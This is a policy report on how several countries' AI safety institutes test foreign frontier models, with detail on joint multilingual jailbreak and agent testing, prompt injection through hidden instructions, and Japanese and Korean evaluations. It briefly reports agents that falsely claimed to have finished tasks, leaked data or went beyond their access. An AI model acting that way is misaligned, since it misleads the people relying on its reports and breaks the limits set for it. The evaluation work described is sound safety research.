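# How Japan, Korea, Canada, France and India chose roles for their AI safety institutes

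## What an AI safety institute can do about models built abroad

An AI safety institute is a public body, or group of public bodies, that studies and evaluates the risks of advanced AI for a government. Britain and the United States created the first two in 2023, and Japan, Korea, Canada, France and India each announced or opened one between February 2024 and January 2025. Companies in the United States, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time), and people in Tokyo or Delhi use them as readily as people in California do. An institute outside the United States therefore has to decide what it can usefully do about models that foreign companies design and release on their own schedule.

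The idea of such institutes came out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), companies had until then only briefed officials on the risks of their models. At the summit, the companies present committed to independent testing of their newest models. Britain launched an institute to develop the skills for this testing but gave it no regulatory powers. The United States placed its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency. By contrast, the European Union's AI Office, which acts as the EU's institute, has legal powers under the EU's AI Act.

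At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, more than twenty countries endorsed the role of these institutes. The EU and ten countries, including Japan, Korea, Canada and France, also signed a statement of intent to form a network to develop good practice, share testing resources and exchange findings. India joined only a broader ministerial statement, and a month later Mohanty and Bharadwaj were still arguing that India should have an institute.

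The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, became the one that other governments studied. It hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports agreements under which OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind shared models with it before release. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, attributes its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The American institute, since 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has followed a less steady course. In 2026 NIST announced a multi-agency task force to evaluate models before public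 release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls a sharp reversal of the White House's earlier hands-off policy.

### Three roles and what they need

A government that cannot copy the British institute can test foreign frontier models on a smaller scale, build testing tools and guidance for others to use, or rely on results from Britain and the United States. Most will combine these options, which differ considerably in cost.

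| Role | Staff | Computing power | Access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing foreign frontier models | Evaluation engineers and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology | Large for tests of AI agents | The public interface at least; early access for results before release | None if developers volunteer; a statute if they refuse |
| Building tools and guidance | Evaluation engineers, standards writers, linguists | Modest | Downloadable models will do | None, unless the guidance is to bind anyone |
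| Relying on British and US results | A few people who can read the results critically | Almost none | To the partner's findings | None, but an agreement between governments helps |

Computing power matters because a single test can use billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which each model had ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with a ceiling of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That allows up to about three billion tokens per model for one choice of settings, and the testers have to run the test again for every setting they want to vary.

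The case for paying for such tests is that nobody else will reliably test for a country's particular concerns. British evaluators concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of people, which matter everywhere, but they have less reason to check whether a model's safeguards still work when a request is in Korean, or whether its advice is sound under Japanese law.

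Tools and guidance have a different advantage, which is that an institute can produce them without a developer's permission. Far more companies and agencies use AI than any institute could examine, and they can apply a sound method to systems that the institute's own staff would never get to. The drawback is that a method yields no information about a particular new model until somebody applies it.

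There is a good case for relying on partners' evaluations. Few people can run them, and developers have reason to share an unreleased model with as few outsiders as possible, because each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on this problem and drew up a matrix that sets types of access against the risks they bring (RUSI, 2026). If Britain has already tested a model competently, a sixth or seventh government may add little by repeating the work.

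But the test results are hard to get. In January 2026 a member of the British parliament asked whether the British institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test. Officials from other countries may hear more in private, but only what the British government decides to tell them.

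### Three levels of access

What testers can learn about a model depends heavily on the form in which they receive it. This would be true, for example, if Korean evaluators wanted to know whether a new American model would help a fraudster impersonate a bank by phone.

If the model is already on sale, an institute can use its public interface like any customer, send it a few hundred requests in Korean and count the refusals. This shows what Korean users will encounter in practice, but not whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter the company added. The company can also change either one overnight.

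If a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded, evaluators can run the model on their own machines. They can repeat a test exactly, change the settings, or retrain the model to remove its refusals and see what capabilities a determined criminal would have. But American developers don't release the weights of their most capable models, so the models tested this way are usually weaker than the ones that prompted the concern.

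Early access means the developer lets the evaluators use the model before release. They could send the same Korean requests, but the answers would help show whether the safeguards are good enough for release, while the developer could still fix them.

Testing a model after its release is too late to delay it. A bad result can still lead to a repair, a warning or even a withdrawal, but people will have been using the model in the meantime, and no one can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Early access makes a delay possible but doesn't give an institute the power to impose one. The British institute, for example, can report a serious flaw, and the developer can still launch on the planned day unless another authority intervenes.

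### The international network and its joint tests

The network that the Seoul signatories had in mind began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Of the five countries in this report, only India is not a member. The network's main practical product has been joint testing, in which several institutes test the same models by a shared method.

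Three institutes outside the five, the American, British and Singaporean, ran the pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. According to the network's report, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, their scores on school arithmetic differed by more than five percentage points, although the model and the questions were the same. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and to the limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%. The American team, which had put more work into its instructions to the model, scored 82.7 on a reading test, while the British team scored 73.3. Two governments could have reached different views of the same model because of choices that neither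 would have thought worth mentioning, which is a fairly strong argument for institutes that work on testing methods.

Japan, Korea, Canada and France joined the second exercise, which the network presented at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full. Singapore ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), on prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). The members translated or checked the prompts, and their own speakers of each language judged the answers. Japan also repeated the Japanese tests independently, and Canada handled Cantonese.

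Across all languages, the human judges found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, with English slightly ahead of most other languages. But against jailbreaking in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. An AI model used as an automatic judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, the highest rate for any language. An institute that tested only in English and relied on an automatic judge would have missed most of this, so the exercise supports national testing, at least for language.

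A second strand of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking skills, partly on a benchmark that France built, with translations from Japan and Korea. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) warned in its summary for the Paris summit that the results of either strand should not be taken as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as e-mail or a web browser to carry out tasks. The same four countries took part. The United States did not, although the testers used an American implementation of one benchmark. Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letters. On tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, the larger, closed-weight model behaved safely about 46% of the time on average, and a smaller, downloadable one about 23%. In the earlier exercise, the best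 results for ordinary conversation were about 99%. Small differences mean little, because each language had only 156 tasks, each run once, so two percentage points is about three tasks. A drop this large is unlikely to be noise, though the models and topics had also changed between exercises.

France contributed tasks to this exercise and tested a different prompt for the automatic judge on a model it hosted itself. Korea tried different randomness settings, which made no significant difference, and different model sizes, with larger models generally doing better. In perhaps the most instructive analysis, Canada's evaluators noticed that agents sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English when a file or web page contained hidden malicious instructions, and concluded that the agents were just less able to carry out those instructions in Farsi. The evaluators expect the models to become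 less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. Canada and Korea also helped analyse a cybersecurity strand that Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran on two downloadable models.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, as they completed their first guidance on good practice, which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also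 lists papers by the Canadian institute, on what evaluators should publish, and by the French one, on what to test first when money and time are short. The network has thus become mostly a venue for tools and guidance, and its joint exercises did not give the four countries early access to anything.

### How secure reliance on partners proved in 2026

The five countries would have to get early results from Britain and the United States, and in 2026 the US government twice restricted what foreigners could see.

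On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and switched both models off for all customers to ensure it complied. The reason for the order is less certain. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details and that it understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, while the news site Semafor reported a fear that a group linked to China had gained access. The British institute had helped to red-team Fable 5 before its launch by deliberately attacking its safeguards, but the order's wording covered British officials too.

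The order affected Korea immediately. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics lost access to Mythos in the same month they had gained it through Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations. They wanted the model to find vulnerabilities in software. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* sensibly separates such access for defenders from access for governments and for independent evaluators, but an order aimed at all foreign nationals cuts off all three. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls (quoted in Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026), and it began to restore access the next day.

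On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, while the claim that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director was Politico's. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies". Both companies declined to comment, but Anthropic had already announced that its Mythos 5.1 model was available only to a set of American organisations, and the British institute's director acknowledged that the institute had no access to it.

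The Trump administration then seems to have reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that the institute would retain access to the most powerful models before their release. In Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, Narayan adds that the institute had received Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was holding back from the public over safety concerns. The British government has therefore confirmed that the institute will keep its access, but the evidence that the US reversed its request comes only from press reports.

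When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan, the minister, said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The assurance covers only Britain's institute. Japanese or Canadian officials waiting for British findings on an American model need the US government to tolerate the test and the British government to share the result. For more than two weeks that autumn, the US government did not tolerate such tests of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

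## Japan: evaluation guidance and common standards first

Japan opened its AI safety institute on 14 February 2024, less than two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it. Ten ministries and agencies set it up with five public research and technical bodies, and AISI Japan's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) calls it a "virtual organization". The secretariat is housed in one of the five bodies, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council in the Cabinet Office considers policy, and companies and ministries lend most of the staff. According to AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2025), the director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

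### The founding mandate

AISI Japan's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, a set of slides from 2024, lists three tasks. First, the institute would survey and study AI safety assessment standards, checking tools, anti-disinformation technology, and cybersecurity. This included "consideration of a testbed environment", a technical set-up for running assessments. Second, it would work out how to carry out assessments in practice. Third, it would cooperate with counterparts abroad, including those in Britain and the United States.

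The slides do not mention frontier models, foreign developers or access to models. The institute had undertaken only to consider a testbed, which might eventually have been used to test an American model, and it stated that it "is not an R&D organization". Any early knowledge of what foreign models could do would presumably have come from London and Washington.

### The guides and the companies that use them

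The institute's first products compared Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST in the United States. The guidelines, which two Japanese ministries published in April 2024, help companies recognise the risks of AI and take measures voluntarily, and the NIST framework serves a similar purpose. Officials had begun to compare the two documents in January 2024, before the institute existed. The first "crosswalk", of 30 April, compared the definitions of seven elements of trustworthy AI and found them similar. Terms with similar definitions can still be used differently, so the second, of 18 September, compared how each document treats its topics in context. It found slight differences in emphasis but no large gap in how the documents use the main terms.

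With this mapping, a Japanese supplier whose American customer asks about the NIST framework can point to the matching parts of the Japanese guidelines. NIST had already matched its framework with other countries' guidelines, so companies can also trace a Japanese term through the NIST framework to those.

The institute published its guide to evaluation perspectives on the same day in September, and its guide to red-teaming a week later. Murakami (村上, 2026), in *JAI-Trust*, counts ten perspectives for judging an AI system and gives sample check items for two. For data quality, a company should ask whether it properly manages the provenance of its data. For verifiability, it should ask whether there is a system card, a document describing what a system does, how its makers tested it and where it falls short.

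Suppose an insurer in Osaka wants to use an American model to build a chatbot that answers customers' questions from its policy documents. To meet the data-quality item, its staff would list every document the chatbot can search, record where each came from and who may change it, and remove policies the company no longer sells. They could then follow the red-teaming guide, which since March 2025 has included a worked example for systems that look up documents before answering. The insurer's testers would first write a risk scenario, such as the chatbot promising cover that the policy excludes. They would then turn it into attack scenarios, such as a customer feeding the chatbot false policy terms, try these out, write up the results and plan fixes.

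The insurer does all of this itself or pays someone else to. The guides are reference material for developers and providers of AI systems, and the institute takes no part in the tests. The insurer learns a good deal about its chatbot but much less about the American model inside it, for which it largely has to trust the developer's own system card.

In September 2025 the institute made the guides easier to follow by releasing an evaluation tool with its source code and test data. AISI Japan's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), explains that companies had needed specialist knowledge and much trial and error to turn the guides into tests. The tool uses existing open-source software such as Inspect for routine automated scoring and adds questions from the Japanese guides. About ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements.

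There is a decent case for starting with guidance. It can reach systems that an institute's staff will never examine, and the Japanese institute had only about 30 full-time and part-time staff in January 2025. Many of the harms Japanese customers might suffer come from how a company sets up a model rather than from the model itself. The government also wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and guidance burdens companies less than a law would.

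The objection to guidance is that it leaves the government without findings of its own. Companies may have tested whether a new American model would help criminals hack Japanese hospitals, but the government won't necessarily know which companies did or what they found. This objection is probably decisive for frontier models, and Japanese officials now largely accept it.

### The turn towards testing

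The institute has little legal basis for a larger role. Japan's AI law, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, is mainly meant to promote research and use. According to Murakami's summary, companies must cooperate with government measures, and the state analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice. The summary includes no requirement to license models or submit them for testing. The institute plans to give technical support to investigations under the law, for instance into deepfakes, which makes it an adviser to the authorities rather than a regulator.

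On 19 December 2025 the prime minister told ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, on a par with Britain's. Four days later the cabinet approved the AI Basic Plan, which called for roughly doubling the staff immediately and for technical evaluation of AI models. But in March 2026 AISI Japan still had about 30 people, about the same number as fourteen months earlier. In May Murakami said the planned size was 60.

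The annual report gives several reasons. People with the right skills are scarce, and civil-service pay limits what the institute can offer them. Under the founding structure, each participating body has its own rules for handling information, and the layers of governance make quick decisions difficult. Delays matter more for testing than for writing guides, because a guide can be published a month late without much harm, whereas evaluators with early access might have only days before a release.

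The same report sets a goal for the institute to be able to evaluate AI itself. The institute would build an environment for third-party evaluation and use it to assess how people might misuse frontier models. Murakami named the British institute as the example to follow, and argued for hands-on tests by citing Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model because of its hacking skills. In June, only six months after the original Basic Plan, the government published a draft revision. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government wrote the draft with models like Mythos in mind and promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers.

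The institute was already doing some technical work. It took part in the network's joint tests and worked with its partner bodies on automating red-teaming attacks that unfold over several messages, as Semitsu (瀬光, 2025), an engineer on loan from Mitsubishi Electric, described in *マルチターン自動レッドチーミングとAISI国際ネットワーク*. Since October 2025 the institute has also led JAI-Trust, a project to build shared safety benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Its eight groups cover bias, harmful conversations, false information, field-specific risks, jailbreaking, data leaks, agents and security.

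JAI-Trust was one subject of the first technical workshop between the Japanese and Korean institutes, on 8 and 9 October 2026. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026) reports that 30 people attended. The Korean institute presented its model evaluations and red-teaming of multimodal models, and the two sides discussed how to test across languages and cultures. They announced no joint project, and the stated aim was only to lay a basis for sharing information.

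The institute published its own tests of foreign models that same month. In a note of 2 October, it compared GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and concluded that advanced skill at writing attack code had so far spread only to a limited extent among downloadable models. Z.ai had released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. After others reported that GLM-5.3 was much better at such attacks, the institute tested it and published the results on 30 October.

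日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the benchmark as 41 tasks built on known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript on web pages. The model writes attack code and submits it to a scoring tool, which runs the code and awards up to 16 points. A full score means the attacker can run any code they like.

On the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The evaluators found in the logs that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model, and reran both Chinese models.

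| Model | Average score (of 16) | Tasks at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |

If the institute had stopped at the first run, it would have told Japanese companies that the new model was nearly harmless. The corrected result reversed the institute's conclusion from four weeks earlier. The lead over Claude should be treated with some caution, because the 5.22 figure also appears in the earlier note and probably comes from the old settings. The test also ran V8 alone, without the browser's other defences, and the model may have seen published attacks on these flaws in its training data.

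Japan could have relied on a partner's result, since the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published a score of about 9.8 for GLM-5.3. The American score took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese evaluators allowed one. The Japanese test added an independent check and a proposal that defenders use such results to help decide which flaws to repair first. The institute acknowledged that it had not tested whether this improves their decisions. The run took about 74 hours, and the estimated usage fee for all 41 tasks was $679, which a small institute could afford.

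### Agreements with American developers

The October tests needed no permission because the models were already public. Testing a model before release, as the British institute does, requires the developer's cooperation, and Japan has arranged much less of this with developers than Britain has.

The institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and another with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. According to AISI Japan's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the two sides exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of models. The OpenAI memorandum is even looser, with the parties agreeing to explore opportunities for cooperation and exchange views on evaluation, benchmarks, cybersecurity and the safety concerns of particular industries, according to AISI Japan's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026).

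Neither summary mentions access to a model, before or after release. Under comparable agreements in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic undertook to give the American institute new models before and after their public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. The full Japanese texts may go further, but a promise of early access would be their most newsworthy provision and an odd one for the summaries to omit. Akinai's list of the Japanese institute's international activities up to October 2026 contains no memorandum with any other developer. AISI Japan wrote in March 2026 that Japan needed to look for ways to work with companies on evaluations, as Britain and the United States already did. Even an agreement that included model access would be subject to US orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

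### The request for vulnerability data

On 5 November 2026, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in a news flash, *因风险不断上升 日本据悉希望美国科技公司共享未公开的软件漏洞* (2026), that Japan wanted American technology companies to share software flaws they had not yet made public. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* describes the companies as AI firms and links the move to a surge in cyberattacks. On 6 November the Japanese government announced an emergency package that includes AI and cyber rescue teams, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). These reports are not evidence that any company agreed to share the flaws.

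Vulnerability data and model tests provide different information. If an American company's model finds a flaw in a file server that Japanese hospitals use, early notice lets the hospitals protect themselves before criminals learn of the flaw, even if the hospitals know nothing about the model. Evaluators can learn only by using the model whether it would write an attack for a stranger who asked, or how easily someone could persuade it not to refuse. A flaw in the file server also stops mattering once everyone has repaired it, while a weakness in the model's safeguards can expose many systems until the developer fixes it.

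Google has offered government agencies, banks and operators of critical infrastructure in Japan early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a frontier model with enhanced cybersecurity skills, and to a tool that helps repair code, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. They will use both to find and fix flaws in software, which may well protect more people in the short run than an evaluation would. But this access doesn't let the institute test the model's safeguards and report problems to Google before release.

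## Korea: testing foreign models and requiring a domestic representative

Korea opened its AI safety institute on 27 November 2024, nine months after Japan, and planned from the start for the institute to evaluate models itself. Korea also passed a law requiring some foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in Korea that acts for them. By late 2026 the institute had evaluated dozens of models, but it still had no reliable way to get access to foreign models before their release.

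### A research institute with two aims

The science ministry set up the institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. The launch announcement, *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea’s AI Research Hub* (2024), describes three sections under a director, Kim Myung-joo. Their job is to deal with risks from AI's technical limits, human misuse and loss of control over AI. Kim said at the launch that the institute was "not a regulatory body" and would support Korean AI companies by reducing risks that hinder their competitiveness abroad.

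These aims fit together well when a Korean company needs a credible safety test to sell its model overseas. They conflict when a test shows that a Korean model is less safe than its American rivals, because publishing the result would hurt a company the institute is supposed to help.

On the day of the launch, 24 Korean organisations signed a memorandum to work with the institute on policy research, evaluation and development. They include Samsung Electronics, Naver, Kakao and LG AI Research, as well as universities and public research bodies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them. The institute's description of its work, *AI Safety Assessment*, covers models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission. It does not mention foreign developers or pre-release testing.

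The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis. It allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists the institute's tasks, including analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and standards, cooperating with other countries and helping companies meet the Act's safety duties. The Act does not require any developer to give the institute a model.

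### Forty-two models and few published scores

Kim said in January 2025 that the institute would evaluate AI services but keep the results confidential, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*. Between then and April 2026, it evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. It published a list of these models in May 2026. Lee (이나연, 2026) writes in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* that the list gives little more than the models' names and what they were tested on, without scores.

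The list therefore showed that the institute had tested a model, but not whether the model was safe. After a visit to the institute, Jung (정현정, 2026) reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* that the tests cover cybersecurity, national security and the behaviour of autonomous agents.

In the best-documented comparison with named foreign models, in December 2025, the institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, evaluated Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. It scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models came out in 2024 and anyone could download them, so the result is weak evidence about the frontier models that Koreans were using by then.

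The first scores the institute published put a Korean model ahead, which is also a little awkward. Lee reports that some in the industry think the institute withheld other results partly because they would expose the gap between the big foreign models and those that Korea's government sponsors. If so, the aim of helping Korean companies has already interfered with informing the public.

Staffing limits what the tests can cover. Only six people at the institute do technical evaluation, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). If the team was no larger earlier, it tested a new model every eleven or twelve days. That pace is feasible for a fixed set of questions with automatic scoring, but it leaves little time to watch an agent attempt a long cyberattack. The science ministry's budget plan for 2027 allocates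 over 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won to safety and trust, as Park (박종진, 2026) reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

The institute partly makes up for this by working with partners. In January 2026 about 30 of its researchers met 11 American officials and scientists for a four-day workshop on how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) lists participants from two American national laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluators need such specialists to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is actually dangerous.

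The science ministry confirmed in August 2026 that none of the 42 evaluations took place before a model's release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). By then, no developer had ever given the Korean government an unreleased model to test for hacking ability.

In a November interview with Kim Dong-won (김동원, 2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작"*, the director listed the institute's part in advance assessments for Kakao and the National Assembly among its achievements. These assessments took place before the two organisations put AI to use, which can be long after a developer releases a model. Parliament's staff might, for example, want a check on a chatbot built on a model that has been on sale for months. Despite the apparent difference, the interview is compatible with the account above, and neither describes early access to a foreign model.

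When Money Today questioned the ministry about its record, the ministry replied that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It said that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and that Japan never had. That was a fair defence in August, but two months later the Japanese institute published scores for named Chinese and American models.

### The joint report with Singapore

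The institute's first detailed report appeared on 15 June 2026. It and Singapore's institute had examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data while doing ordinary work. Nobody tried to trick the agents, whereas in most research on leaks an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page.

The test had 12 tasks in areas such as customer service, office work and software operations. Each institute built its own test software and ran the same scenarios. The agent worked in a loop, reasoning about the task, calling a tool such as a file search, and reading the result before its next step, while another model played the user. The evaluators looked for five kinds of failure:

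- not recognising that data is sensitive
- ignoring who will see it
- breaking a stated policy
- sharing more than the task needs
- going beyond the access the agent should have

The two institutes found agents that completed their tasks while mishandling data. In a hypothetical case, an agent asked to e-mail a team its holiday rota might copy in the whole personnel spreadsheet, revealing who is on sick leave and why. A test that checks only whether the rota arrived would pass that agent. Singapore AISI concludes that correct task completion is not enough to show that an agent is safe. Lee adds that some agents also claimed to have finished a task without having used the tools it required.

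Because two teams used separate software, the findings are less likely to come from a quirk in one team's set-up. Such quirks had distorted scores in the network's pilot. But the report covers only 12 tasks, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur in real offices. It also identifies the foreign models only as A, B, C and so on, so a Korean bank could not use it to choose the safer of two agents.

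After the report came out, the director promised to publish as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company refused, and said the institute might hide some names at a company's request. This is a real change from the confidentiality of January 2025, but a developer with a bad result could still keep its name out of the published evaluation.

### Agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

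Korea reached agreements with three leading developers within about two months in 2026. The institute itself signed only the one with OpenAI.

| Developer | Signed for Korea by | Date | Work planned with the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Science ministry | April 2026 | Safety frameworks and testing methods |
| OpenAI | The institute | 17 June 2026 | Sharing evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields; tests based on Korean data |
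| Anthropic | Science ministry | June 2026, announced on the 18th | Red-teaming of AI agents; tests of safety and misuse in Korean |

The OpenAI agreement extends one the company made with the ministry in October 2025. Korea's institute was the fourth to sign with OpenAI, after those of the United States, Britain and Japan, according to Park (박종진, 2026) in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*. The two sides will exchange technical information to develop evaluations that reflect the Korean language and society. Lee reports that they plan to run joint tests with the institute's own Korean data. The Anthropic agreement also covers cybersecurity. The partners will look for vulnerabilities in finance and other sectors and quickly share information about threats, according to Kim Mi-jung (김미정, 2026) in *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결*.

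None of these accounts mentions early access. All three developers can grant it, because they take part in the American government's tests before release. In November 2026 the director still described access to models as a problem to solve, and said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to run a test. He hopes to get access through diplomacy and new rules.

Anthropic reached its agreement with Korea that June, less than a week after the US issued an order against foreign access to the company's newest models. A memorandum with the science ministry could not override that order, so even a promise of access might have had little effect.

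### The argument for testing in Korean

The director's main argument for local tests is that the same model can give safer answers in English than in Korean, so a good score in tests abroad doesn't show that the model is safe for Korean users. The network's joint tests support this, at least for jailbreaking.

Some risks hardly arise outside Korea, so translation alone will not fix the problem. In June 2026 the telecoms company KT and Korea University published KSAFE-MM, a safety benchmark for models that handle images as well as text. Its subjects include *jeonse* fraud and Dokdo, according to Seo (서영욱, 2026), *KT, 한국형 AI 안전성 평가 기준 공개…전세사기·독도 이슈 반영*. Under a *jeonse* lease a tenant pays the landlord a very large deposit instead of monthly rent, and swindlers find ways to keep the deposit. Dokdo is a group of islets that Korea controls and Japan claims. An evaluator in London would probably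 not think to test whether a model will help draft a deceptive *jeonse* contract.

This is a strong argument for Korean tests but a weaker one for giving a Korean government body early access. KT built its benchmark without such access, and a developer could run Korean questions itself before release if the institute supplied them. The agreement with OpenAI is a step toward this arrangement. The institute would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly and report bad results, just as the Osaka insurer in the Japanese example has to trust a system card.

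Korean testing also matters to the institute's commercial aim. The director wants other countries to accept Korean results so that companies don't have to repeat nearly the same test in every market. He has asked the government for a shared facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could test their systems. He wants private firms to specialise in particular risks and does not expect the institute to do all the testing.

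### Who must appoint a domestic representative

The AI Basic Act approaches foreign companies from another direction. A company with no address or business office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* and a legal summary by Chambers and Partners set out:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
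- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a fine for disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a violation

Under the Act, the representative submits the results of the safety measures required for the largest models. It also asks the ministry to rule on whether a system is "high-impact", meaning it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. For high-impact systems, the representative supports the required safety measures. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the foreign company as having broken them.

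A hypothetical Toronto company offers a free companion chatbot. It earned 8 billion won last year, all from AI services, so it falls below both revenue thresholds, and the ministry has never fined it. The chatbot averaged 900,000 daily users in Korea in October, 1 million in November and 1.3 million in December. The three-month average is about 1.07 million, so the company has to appoint a domestic representative. If the December figure had been 1 million, the average would have been about 970,000 and the company would not have had to appoint one.

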